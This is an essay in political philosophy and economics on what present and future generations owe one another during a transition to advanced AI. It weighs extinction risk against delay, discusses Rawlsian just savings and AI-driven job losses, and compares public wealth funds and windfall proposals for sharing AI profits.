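Caution lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to 76% if a successful launch would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, and from 33% to 15% if it would raise life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years. Caution makes a large difference when the benefits are modest, but even a very cautious person would accept a terrible risk for a life expectancy of 1,400 years if only the years of people now alive counted.

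Buchak argues that we should by default be this cautious when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we do not know, including future people. A carpool driver who finds the seat belts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she does not need it to stop for repairs, even if they arrive late. This supports waiting for the sake of people who will be born in any case, although a passenger on the way to hospital could reasonably object to stopping.

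Martin Peterson raised a more technical problem for strict precautionary rules by proving that the precautionary principle conflicts with several widely accepted principles of rational choice. Its defenders replied that his proof does not cover cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or outcomes are too different to compare. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends the proof to both cases, so Aldred's reading of Rawls does not avoid the conflict. Buchak's approach does avoid it, as long as shifting probability from a bad outcome to a good one always counts as an improvement.

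### Harsanyi and Rawls on the worst-off person

Rawls used maximin mainly to choose principles of justice. He imagined people agreeing on the rules of their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their wealth, talents and social position. He thought they would choose the difference principle, which judges institutions by how well they treat whoever is worst off, because any of them might end up in that position. Maximin then becomes a rule for distributing goods between people.

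Harsanyi had used the same kind of thought experiment before Rawls, but he thought people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone. They would then choose the society with the highest average well-being. He argued that following maximin means behaving as if one were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and that nothing justifies this. He imagined two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One was otherwise healthy, while the other had terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient would get the drug, which Harsanyi thought was plainly wrong.

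Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense", since a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people. Rawls's answer helps even less with AI, because few choices are larger in scale than whether to build superintelligence. Harsanyi's article, written in 1973, ends by listing dilemmas that technology might soon create, including a doubling of the human lifespan and computers that could truly compete with people.

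A better reply is that Harsanyi mistook the purpose of Rawls's theory. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men expressed different moral ideals, and that neither made a technical mistake about decisions under uncertainty. Rawls wanted to model impartiality and reciprocity between independent people, while Harsanyi's ideal was impersonal, with everyone's well-being added together. On this reading, we can defend the difference principle without believing that a sensible person would turn down the job in Chicago. But a moral ideal about how citizens should treat each other doesn't show that a government should use maximin to decide about a dangerous technology.

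### Why maximin would forbid saving

Applied directly to generations, the difference principle has the strange result that the first generation should save nothing for the second. Suppose the first generation has 10 units of wealth, and the second has 10 plus twice whatever the first saves. If the first saves *s*, it keeps 10 − *s* and the second gets 10 + 2*s*. Any saving makes the first generation the worse-off one, so the principle requires *s* = 0. This would be true even if each unit saved became a hundred.

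The HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* gives the general result that, without population growth or technical progress, the just rate of saving under maximin is zero. Harsanyi points out that technical progress does not justify saving either, because it makes later people richer anyway, so saving for them takes from the poor to give to the rich. If our ancestors had followed maximin, we would all be much poorer.

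In *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (Solow, 1973; published in 1974), the economist Robert Solow applied the rule to an economy that uses up natural resources such as oil. He found that the rule requires each generation to consume the same amount per person, at the highest level that can last. A generation may use oil as long as it leaves enough machinery and buildings to make up for the loss, but it need not make its descendants any richer, so a society that started poor would stay poor.

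Rawls saw the problem and did not apply maximin between generations in this way. He proposed a separate principle of just savings, which sets how much each generation must save for the next. Harsanyi complained that Rawls reached this principle by assuming that people behind the veil of ignorance care about their descendants but are otherwise selfish. Harsanyi admitted that utilitarians had the opposite difficulty, since under Frank Ramsey's 1928 calculation a country could have to save well over half its income.

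Waiting for safer AI resembles saving, because people alive now give up some chance of a cure so that later people can inherit a safer world. If those later people were sure to be richer and healthier than Ada, maximin would forbid asking her to wait for their sake. But they might instead live under a permanent dictatorship, which could leave them much worse off than she is.

### Which generation is worst off

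Most people in history were poor, and many died in childhood. If the worst-off person who ever lived was a starving infant ten thousand years ago, no decision about AI can improve that infant's life, so maximin again gives no answer. The obvious remedy is to leave out people nobody can help.

Among those we can still affect, a child whom an unsafe AI kills at five is as badly off as one who dies of leukaemia at five while developers wait. Both lose nearly all of a normal life. Strict maximin ranks policies equally if each leaves some child in this position, but under leximin the number of such children also matters. A failed launch would kill about two billion children and a ten-year wait would leave tens of millions to die, so waiting is clearly better for the worst off than a failed launch. But if the launch would have succeeded, waiting would have let many children die without preventing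 a catastrophe.

A woman born into permanent servitude could be worse off than either child. Rawls compares people by their whole lives, and hers might contain seventy years of fear and forced labour with nothing to make up for them. If such a life is worse than a short and happy one, maximin implies that we should fear lock-in more than extinction. Developers would then have to worry more about who will control a superintelligence, even if it is perfectly obedient.

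If we judge a future only by its worst-off member, we may have to accept the disturbing conclusion that a painless end to humanity is better than thousands of happy centuries with one tortured prisoner. A long future will almost certainly contain somebody who is utterly wretched, whereas extinction ensures that nobody is ever born into servitude. Rawls did not face this result because he assumed that society would continue from one generation to the next. Those who share his concern for the worst off need some other reason to care whether society continues.

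## What the generation living through the transition should bear

Rawls never said exactly how much his principle of just savings requires each generation to save, but in his later work he described how to look for the answer. He imagined people who do not know which generation they belong to asking what fraction of their society's income they would save at each level of wealth if every generation followed the same rule. They cannot demand heavy saving from their ancestors unless they would save as much in the same circumstances.

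*Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) describes two stages of just saving. While a society is still building just institutions, it must add to its machinery, schools and knowledge, at a low rate while it is poor and a higher one as it grows richer. Once those institutions are secure, it no longer has to make net savings. People must then maintain the institutions and the wealth that supports them, but do not owe their successors a higher standard of living.

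Before that point, earlier people bear burdens for benefits that only later people enjoy. In his 1784 essay on universal history, Immanuel Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will live in the building their ancestors worked on. He thought this unavoidable if a species of mortal beings is to develop its abilities fully. Rawls, whom Picchio quotes, called the feeling that this is unfair "entirely natural" but "misplaced", reasoning that economic benefits can only flow forward in time and nobody can be blamed for that.

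Saving leaves the first generation worse off. In Picchio's example, every generation has 2 units of wealth if nobody saves. If people save, the first generation has 1, the second has 3 and all later ones have 5. Maximin rules out saving because it leaves the worst-off generation with 1 unit instead of 2. Picchio argues that someone who might belong to any of these generations should aim for the best outcome instead, partly because having 1 unit instead of 2 is bearable. That argument no longer works if saving would ruin or kill the first generation's members, which limits what anyone can use it to ask of them.

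### Lost jobs or a longer wait

If AI comes fast, the generation living through the transition may lose jobs and see its communities upended, while later people inherit a richer economy. If AI comes slowly, that generation forgoes income and cures, and some of its members die before the cures arrive, while later people inherit a safer world. Rawls's principle gives much more support to asking for the sacrifices of a slow transition than for those of a fast one.

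A fifty-year-old translator who loses her trade to AI in a country with secure and just institutions may have far richer grandchildren as a result, but on Rawls's view she does not owe them that wealth. Her contemporaries may still choose the technology for their own reasons. They then have to justify the change by what it does for her and others who lose by it, and cannot claim that she owes the sacrifice to future generations.

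Waiting is easier to defend because the duty to preserve just institutions never ends, and Rawls ranks it above raising living standards, even for the poorest. If a ten-year wait would greatly reduce the risk of a permanent dictatorship, he could ask the living to accept it. Most of us would have wanted people in 1930 to go without some new inventions for ten years if that had spared us such a risk, but few would have asked them to go without antibiotics for a century to make a small risk slightly smaller.

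The principle is less helpful about how to divide the burden within a generation. A ten-year wait may do very little harm to 10-year-old Ben, but 85-year-old Ada may die before it ends. Rawls was also thinking mainly of people consuming less, which is a much smaller sacrifice than dying of a disease that AI might have cured. Many countries are still building the courts, schools and hospitals that a just society needs. If AI would help them pay for these, faster growth could be part of the saving that Rawls requires.

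### Engels' pause

During the Industrial Revolution, British workers waited decades for much of the benefit of the new machines. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares the growth of output per worker with the growth of real wages, meaning what workers' pay could buy.

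| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

If wages had kept pace with output, the average worker in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker rose by about a fifth and the average real wage did not rise. Many people would have spent most of their working lives in that period.

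Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. In his explanation, the new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and owners invested part of those profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to meet the demand, and wages began to rise with output.

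If Allen is right, much of Britain's later prosperity came from letting profits grow while wages stood still. Rawls would have asked little of people as poor as the mill workers. They also had no say in the arrangement, since most of them could not vote. The owners kept the capital.

Other historians dispute that technology caused the pause. Gregory Clark, whom Allen criticises, thinks workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than capitalists did. *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) uses newer data and finds that labour's share changed little. Output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but about as fast as wages measured against the prices of what workers produced. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere". Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) blame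 rapid population growth for holding wages down. These disagreements matter less to who bore the hardship than to whether we should expect new technology to cause it again.

Even on Allen's account, a similar pause might not end by itself. British wages recovered as investment caught up, because employers still needed people to work with the new machines. If AI could do nearly all the work, employers could respond to higher profits by buying more AI, and wages might never catch up.

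### Jobs and wages so far

In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining. The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. They suspect AI, but add that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also be responsible. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

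Layoffs are easier to count, but companies' explanations for them are not very reliable. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable in those five months, so the monthly figures must partly reflect other things, such as the timing of a few large announcements.

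Goldman also estimates that construction connected to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the usual trend would predict. These jobs help electricians but do little for a laid-off copywriter, and they end when the buildings are finished.

American workers are also getting a smaller share of the country's income. Their pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and this could be the first year since 1929 in which they get less than half. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites a different official measure, which fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. This fall is roughly as large as the one Allen finds in Britain and took less than half the time. But it began more than twenty years before businesses started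 using generative AI, so AI could have caused only the most recent part of it.

The best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. They find no widespread job loss. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

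The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and account for interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it predates generative AI. They therefore describe their findings as early signs and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same problem in unemployment figures. In the summer of 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. Both studies could be right, since a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, leaving fewer graduates in the exposed occupation without adding to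 unemployment.

So far, the burden seems to fall mainly on people trying to start white-collar careers, though nobody knows how much of it is due to AI. The burden could grow quickly. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's forecast that companies will probably put off many AI layoffs until a recession, as they have with earlier automation.

### Whether richer descendants have weaker claims

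If income per person grows by 2% a year, people in seventy years will be about four times as rich as we are. Asking a translator today to give up her livelihood so that they can be five times as rich instead looks like taking from the poor to give to the rich. Their wealth also weakens any complaint they might have that we delayed AI.

There are good replies to this argument. A small sacrifice now might produce enormous benefits later, and the philosopher Steven Wall argues that even a view that prioritizes the worse off can allow such a sacrifice. Picchio goes further, arguing that people behind Rawls's veil would choose a principle requiring continual growth, because they could hope to belong to a late and very rich generation. Averages can also mislead. Britain was much richer in 1830 than in 1800, but its workers would have had little reason to think this weakened their claims on anyone.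 Later people could have a high average income and still include billions who own nothing and whose work nobody needs.

On balance, later generations' greater wealth seems to weaken their claim to more income, as long as they share it reasonably well, because an extra thousand pounds matters less to someone who already has plenty. But being rich doesn't make life or freedom matter less. A rich person who is killed or enslaved loses as much as a poor one, and no income she had before makes up for it.

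Using future wealth to dismiss a risk of catastrophe involves another mistake. Suppose that people a century from now have an 80% chance of being ten times as rich as we are, and a 20% chance of living under a dictatorship that leaves them with nothing. On average, they would be eight times as rich as we are. But a precaution against the dictatorship helps them only if they would otherwise have nothing, so the wealth they might have had is no reason to skip it.

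The living have to compare what they would give up with the loss of freedom or life, and cannot treat the precaution as a gift to people who are already rich. This doesn't mean that they must accept any sacrifice, however large, for any reduction in the risk.

### People who are already badly off

In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues object that talk of extinction diverts attention from people whom AI and other problems are harming now. They worry that longtermism could be used to justify sacrificing the rights and interests of living people. They quote Amia Srinivasan, who asks sarcastically why anyone should pay for malaria nets when there is a robot apocalypse to stop. Jecker and colleagues also distrust the people giving the warnings, since many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders who profit from AI.

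The philosopher Toby Ord replies that neglecting the future privileges the living, a tiny minority, over everyone who may come later. This appeal to numbers, like Bostrom's sum over galaxies, will not persuade a poor family. MacAskill compares longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whose work later generations are grateful for. Jecker and colleagues answer that those movements responded to injustices of their own time, and that people who never exist because AI wiped out humanity have not been wronged.

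A better reply is that poor people would die in an AI catastrophe too, and have less power than anyone to prevent it. Protecting them doesn't require them to bear the burden. When Anthropic briefly delayed training its next model, the company and its customers bore most of the burden. A delay of many years, however, could keep a useful medicine from people who have few others. Rich countries that want such a delay could pay for the bed nets, vaccines and clinics that already save lives. If they asked for the delay and did not pay, the complaint would be justified.

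Jecker and colleagues want governments to consider extinction alongside other dangers, and to make the transition to AI fair to groups that fared badly in earlier changes.

### What the transition generation can claim

People who bear more than their share of the transition's costs can fairly ask for insurance against them. Losing a job to AI is largely a matter of luck, and the harm can last. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are the hardest hit. Suppose AI displaced one worker in 11, as Goldman thinks it could, and each lost a third of their pay. If everyone had earned the same, the other ten could cover the whole loss by giving up about 3% of their pay. Governments could instead borrow the money and let later, richer taxpayers repay it, which would partly answer Kant's concern that earlier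 generations work for the benefit of later ones.

Ordinary unemployment insurance would miss many of the people affected, because it usually covers only those who have already had a job. If Burning Glass is right that employers are mostly cutting back on hiring, a fair scheme would also have to help people who never got a first job.

Retraining is a weaker remedy than politicians often suggest. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven of these workers could move into growing work with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs. A 58-year-old cashier may reasonably doubt that two years of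 unpaid study would be worth it, so people who ask her to retrain should at least cover her living costs. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, would rather use gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services than rely on cash payments.

The transition generation can also claim a say in the pace of change, a say that most British mill workers never had. Rawls thought a society may decide to work less or scale back its industry, even if this leaves everyone poorer than they could be. A majority could therefore choose slower growth without wronging its successors, provided it kept their institutions safe. It would not be as free to vote for a faster launch of advanced AI that put those institutions at serious risk, even if most voters expected to gain from it.

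## How the gains from AI should be shared across generations

Suppose advanced AI arrives safely and raises a country's income per person from $50,000 to $500,000 a year, after inflation. Nadia is born there in 2060 to parents with no savings. If machines do almost all the work, most of that income goes to the people who own them, and Nadia owns none. Her generation is rich on average, but it is not obvious what she can claim from the people who own its wealth.

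### Three standards

The least demanding standard is sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough for a decent life. If that costs $30,000 a year, Nadia can claim $30,000. Her country could pay everyone this amount with 6% of its income, so it would have no excuse for refusing. But under this standard, she has no complaint if other people her age inherit millions a year.

A second standard is that later people should be no worse off than we were. If "worse off" refers to what people have, Nadia can claim $50,000, the average before AI. If it refers to opportunity, a cheque for that amount is not enough. A poor child born in 2000 could hope to learn a trade and perhaps overtake richer classmates. Nadia would live comfortably on the cheque, but nothing she did would improve her position, and she would depend on the state to keep paying.

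The third standard would give people a share in proportion to what humanity contributed in common. Companies trained their models on text that huge numbers of people wrote. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders describes this material as "spanning generations" and concludes that the wealth it produces must benefit humanity. If the common contribution accounts for a fifth of the country's income, an equal division gives Nadia $100,000. If it accounts for a twentieth, she gets $25,000, which is less than she needs for a decent life.

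It is hard to see how anyone could calculate the right fraction. The models need both the text and the chips to work, so writers and chipmakers could each claim credit for the whole. But any single author could claim almost nothing, because the models would work just as well without her books.

Nadia also wrote none of the text. A living novelist whose books a company copied without permission may have a claim to payment, but that claim belongs to her and perhaps her heirs. Nadia's claim has to rest on the language, mathematics and literature that dead people left to everyone. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) point out that patents and copyrights expire, which returns knowledge to the public. It seems fair for people born later to share in what others earn from this common inheritance. But Sanders's comparison with oil goes too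 far, because burning oil uses it up, while Nadia can still read everything the companies used.

Crowcroft and colleagues propose giving future generations access to AI rather than money. They want the law to treat access as a civil right and to limit energy use, so that present users do not worsen living conditions for future ones. They expect access to shrink as demand outgrows power supplies and networks. That forecast relies on a thought experiment in which 1.47 billion smartphone users each generate 60 requests a second at peak times, which seems far too many. Even if energy is plentiful, companies could still charge more for their best models than Nadia can afford. Free access to an excellent AI doctor or tutor would help her a great deal, but it would not give her an income, because no employer would pay her to use a system that everyone else has too.

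### When work no longer lets people catch up

Under any of these standards, how much Nadia needs from other people depends on what she can earn. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that people born without capital may lose their means of catching up.

Wages have tended to rise as capital accumulated, as they did in Britain after Engels' pause, because machines needed workers. Trammell and Patel think this kept inequality from growing indefinitely through saving alone. Without more workers, each extra machine adds less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. But if robots can do all the work, including building more robots, an owner can keep earning from an extra machine however many others there are.

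This would also change what one generation passes to the next. Young people now save part of their wages for retirement, and the capital they build up raises the next generation's wages by making its work more productive. Without that link, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. Trammell and Patel think a family that spent its fortune could essentially never recover.

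People would start from very unequal positions. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held shares in public companies, while the poorest half own 1%. Many poorer families have much of their wealth in their homes, which can't be used to build robots. Countries would have a similar problem. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment and making their workers more productive, but this would no longer help them catch up if nobody needed the workers.

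In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks the essay goes too quickly from a falling labour share to one near zero. He says the share of income that goes to workers could fall a long way and then settle. For it to reach zero, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires investors to earn enough on every additional machine to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want 3%, new machines must always earn at least 33% a year.

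Wages can also rise while workers' share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) finds that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In Nadia's country, wages would average $50,000 per person even if workers received only 10% of all income, and $30,000 if they received 6%. If she could earn the average, the first two standards would give her a claim on other people only if the share fell below those levels, while the third would give her a claim in any case.

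In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers another reason why labour might keep a large share of income, though he doubts that it will. People may want some things, such as live concerts, precisely because humans make them. Machines can multiply while the number of human performers per listener cannot, so even a mild taste for human work could eventually lead people to spend most of their money on it. But people will also spend money on land and beautiful beaches, which will stay scarce too, and armies will keep buying more machines to outdo each other. Going to a concert also takes time away from entertainment that machines may have made far better. Trammell still thinks wages could rise while labour's share approaches zero.

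Albrecht has good reason to doubt that workers' share of income will reach zero, but inheritance could become decisive well before that. If workers received 10% of income, Nadia could live as well as people do now and still have no realistic way to join the owners. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the essay also assumes everyone will keep respecting property claims indefinitely, however large they become. If they don't, both a billionaire's shares and those a public fund holds for Nadia may become worthless.

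### Anthropic's share offering

Investors are already buying claims to AI's future profits. Anthropic, which describes itself as a public benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders), first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion.

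Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each.

In one respect the offering spreads ownership. Trammell and Patel worry that the fastest-growing companies stay private, so only large investors can buy in. In October, Dina reported in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026) that the company might reserve up to a fifth of the offering for individuals. But anyone who buys now pays a price that already reflects the profits investors expect. The gains from Anthropic's early growth have gone to its founders, staff and first backers. They took a real risk that the company would fail, and deserve some reward for it. People not yet born had no chance to take that risk, and Nadia will have to buy shares from whoever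 owns them in her day, if she can afford to.

### Rules and funds for later generations

Governments and researchers have devised several ways to save part of a windfall for people who come later.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who is entitled | Protection against early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartwick's rule | The generation that uses up a resource | Everyone later, through the capital they inherit | None beyond the rule itself |
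| Norway's oil fund | The oil industry, through taxes and the state's own share of the fields | Norwegians, through public spending | A guideline that parliament can override |
| Alaska's oil fund | Oil companies, through royalties | Residents, through yearly cheques and public services | The constitution protects the principal but not the earnings |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign it and later make enormous profits | Humanity in general | No fixed rule |
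| Sanders's bill | Shareholders in large AI companies | Americans | A yearly payout limit that Congress can change |

The economist John Hartwick worked out in 1977 how a society could use up a resource without making later people poorer. It has to invest all the rent from the resource (the price minus the cost of extraction) in lasting capital, such as machines and buildings. If a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to extract, the society must invest the other $50. Consumption can then stay level forever, as Solow's version of maximin requires, provided that capital can substitute well enough for oil and the population does not grow. The rule keeps later people from being worse off on average, but it does not ensure that every one of them owns some of the capital.

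AI might use up the earning power of human work, which nearly every child has so far been born with, though it does not use up the text that companies train it on. Hartwick's reasoning, extended to this case, implies that the people who profit from replacing labour should invest enough to replace the income that later children can no longer earn. That would be extremely expensive, since a fund that paid out 3% a year would need about $1.7 million per person to provide each with $50,000 a year.

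No existing fund is close to that size. Norway's holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. Norway puts the state's net income from oil into the fund. Since 2017, its guideline has been to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, which is the fund's expected return after inflation. That comes to roughly $11,700 per citizen, which the government spends through its budget rather than paying it directly to citizens. Parliament can spend more than 3% in a bad year, as it did during the pandemic.

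Alaska's constitution requires the state to save a quarter of its oil royalties in a fund, so the living may spend most of the rest. No one may spend the fund's principal, but legislators control its earnings. The fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. It held over $89 billion, and state law allows a yearly withdrawal of about 5% of its average value, or around $6,000 per resident. Most of that now pays for state services. Future Alaskans can count on inheriting the principal, but not on receiving a payment of any given size.

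Whether a fund lasts depends on its payout rate. The amount it holds per person grows each year by roughly

return after inflation − payout rate − population growth.

If a fund earns 4% a year and the population grows by 0.5% a year, paying out 3% of the fund each year lets the amount per person grow by 0.5% a year. Paying out 5% makes it shrink by 1.5% a year, so it halves in about 46 years.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion, or a tenth of its profits.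 Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its third-quarter revenue were profit and it earned that much every quarter for a year.

A company can sign such a promise at little expected cost while it is unlikely to win the whole market. The promise also fits the argument from common contribution, because the money could go to people in every country. However, the proposal leaves open how recipients would divide the money between generations. Without a further rule, whoever controls the payments could spend all the money each year, leaving nothing for people born after the profits end.

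More recent proposals would give shares to the public. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, OpenAI called in April 2026 for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay returns directly to citizens, and Anthropic had endorsed similar ideas about six months earlier. In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

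Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill from June 2026, would make companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue issue enough new shares for the government to own half. Someone who owned 10% of a company would then own 5%. The companies would have to give the government more shares whenever they issued new ones, so later Americans would still own half. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

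A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The fund would have to be nearly fifty times as large to replace an income of $50,000 for each person.

The bill protects later generations somewhat by limiting payouts to 5% of the fund's value a year and barring payouts that would force a sale of the shares. But young companies often pay no dividends, so the fund's managers might have to sell shares anyway or pay out less. A 5% payout would eat into the fund if AI shares earned ordinary returns. It would be far too cautious if full automation pushed returns many times higher, as Trammell and Patel expect, because people alive now would get little while their successors became enormously rich. The fund would also hold only AI companies, which newer rivals could ruin, whereas Norway's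 fund spreads its money over thousands of companies.

Sanders also limits the benefits to Americans, though people all over the world wrote the training text. If humanity's common contribution entitles people to a share, a child in Malawi has as much right to one as a child in Vermont.

Schneier argues in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that public shareholding would give companies more influence over the government. He thinks Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change, and he would rather tax AI companies. His concern is a serious one for later generations, because if every voter received a cheque from AI profits, a government would find it harder to slow development when the technology became dangerous.

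A government could instead pay for its shares. *Wind of change*, in the newsletter betterthanrandom, reports that the United States took a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 in return for $8.9 billion in grants. Buying large stakes in AI companies would cost far more, and Prospect reports that economists have warned a fund would add to federal debt. If it did, Nadia would inherit the debt along with the shares.

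### Whether sharing slows the gains

The main objection to claiming AI profits early is that investors will invest less. Suppose a start-up needs $80 million and has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $1 billion. The expected return is $100 million, so an investor might go ahead. If the government will take half the shares of any company that succeeds, the expected return falls to $50 million, and the investor will put the money elsewhere. A 5% stake leaves $95 million, so the start-up still gets its money. The Windfall Clause would not affect this investor, since it applies only to profits far larger than a billion-dollar company could make.

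Taxing capital could slow investment, delaying cures for people like 85-year-old Ada and leaving Nadia's generation with a smaller economy. Trammell and Patel accept this drawback because they see almost no other way to contain inequality. If growth fell from 10% to 8% a year, the economy after 35 years would be about half the size it would otherwise have been. Nadia would still be better off with a modest share of the smaller economy than with nothing from the larger one, but Ada might not live to see the cures.

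Albrecht replies that taxing capital would hurt workers too. Savers who expect a lower return will spend more and invest less, leaving workers with fewer machines and lower wages. Even if an international agreement stopped investors from moving their money abroad, they could still choose to save less. His argument is strongest while most people still live on wages, and it counts against a heavy tax on capital during the transition.

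Trammell and Patel report that about half the money people leave to their heirs is left over because they died sooner than they had planned for. Taxing large inheritances should therefore discourage saving and investment less than taxing living investors. Trammell and Patel would use some of the money to top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every baby, which would give Nadia capital of her own from birth.

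They also describe a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds divided equally, which in their model does not discourage saving. If people in Nadia's country spent $300,000 a year on average, a 10% tax would give everyone $30,000, enough for a decent life. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, likewise favour a tax-funded basic income if capital owners come to receive all national income. Such a tax could guarantee everyone enough to live decently with little loss of growth, but ownership would still become more concentrated. To also give Nadia a lasting share of the machines, her country would have to redistribute capital and probably accept slower growth.

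## Keeping later generations' options open

Nadia could receive a generous income from a public fund in 2060 and still have no say in how her country is run, what its schools teach or what its machines are for. On one view of justice between generations, this would wrong her, because the living owe later people a range of choices and should not pick a way of life for them. *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (Page, 1982) contrasts a focus on opportunity, or what later people will be able to do, with an approach that adds up each generation's well-being and counts later well-being for less.

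### Options, opportunities and freedom

In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss treats the planet as property held in trust, with each generation both a beneficiary and a trustee for those who follow. In 1989 she set out three principles of fairness between generations, which the National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) lists as conservation of options, quality and access. Under the first, each generation should conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that it does not "unduly restrict" the options later people have for solving their problems. A generation that drains an aquifer and invests the proceeds may leave its grandchildren as rich as it was, but without the option of farming the land.

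The political philosopher Brian Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, starts from the principle that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they are not responsible for. People born in 2100 will not be responsible for the world they inherit, so it is unjust to leave them fewer opportunities than we have. Because preferences adapt, Barry does not measure what we owe them by how satisfied they will be. People who have never seen a forest or voted in an election may not miss either. Course notes on the article, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, add that we cannot imagine in detail what later people will think a good life is, but we know they will need food, clean water, housing, healthcare and education to live one.

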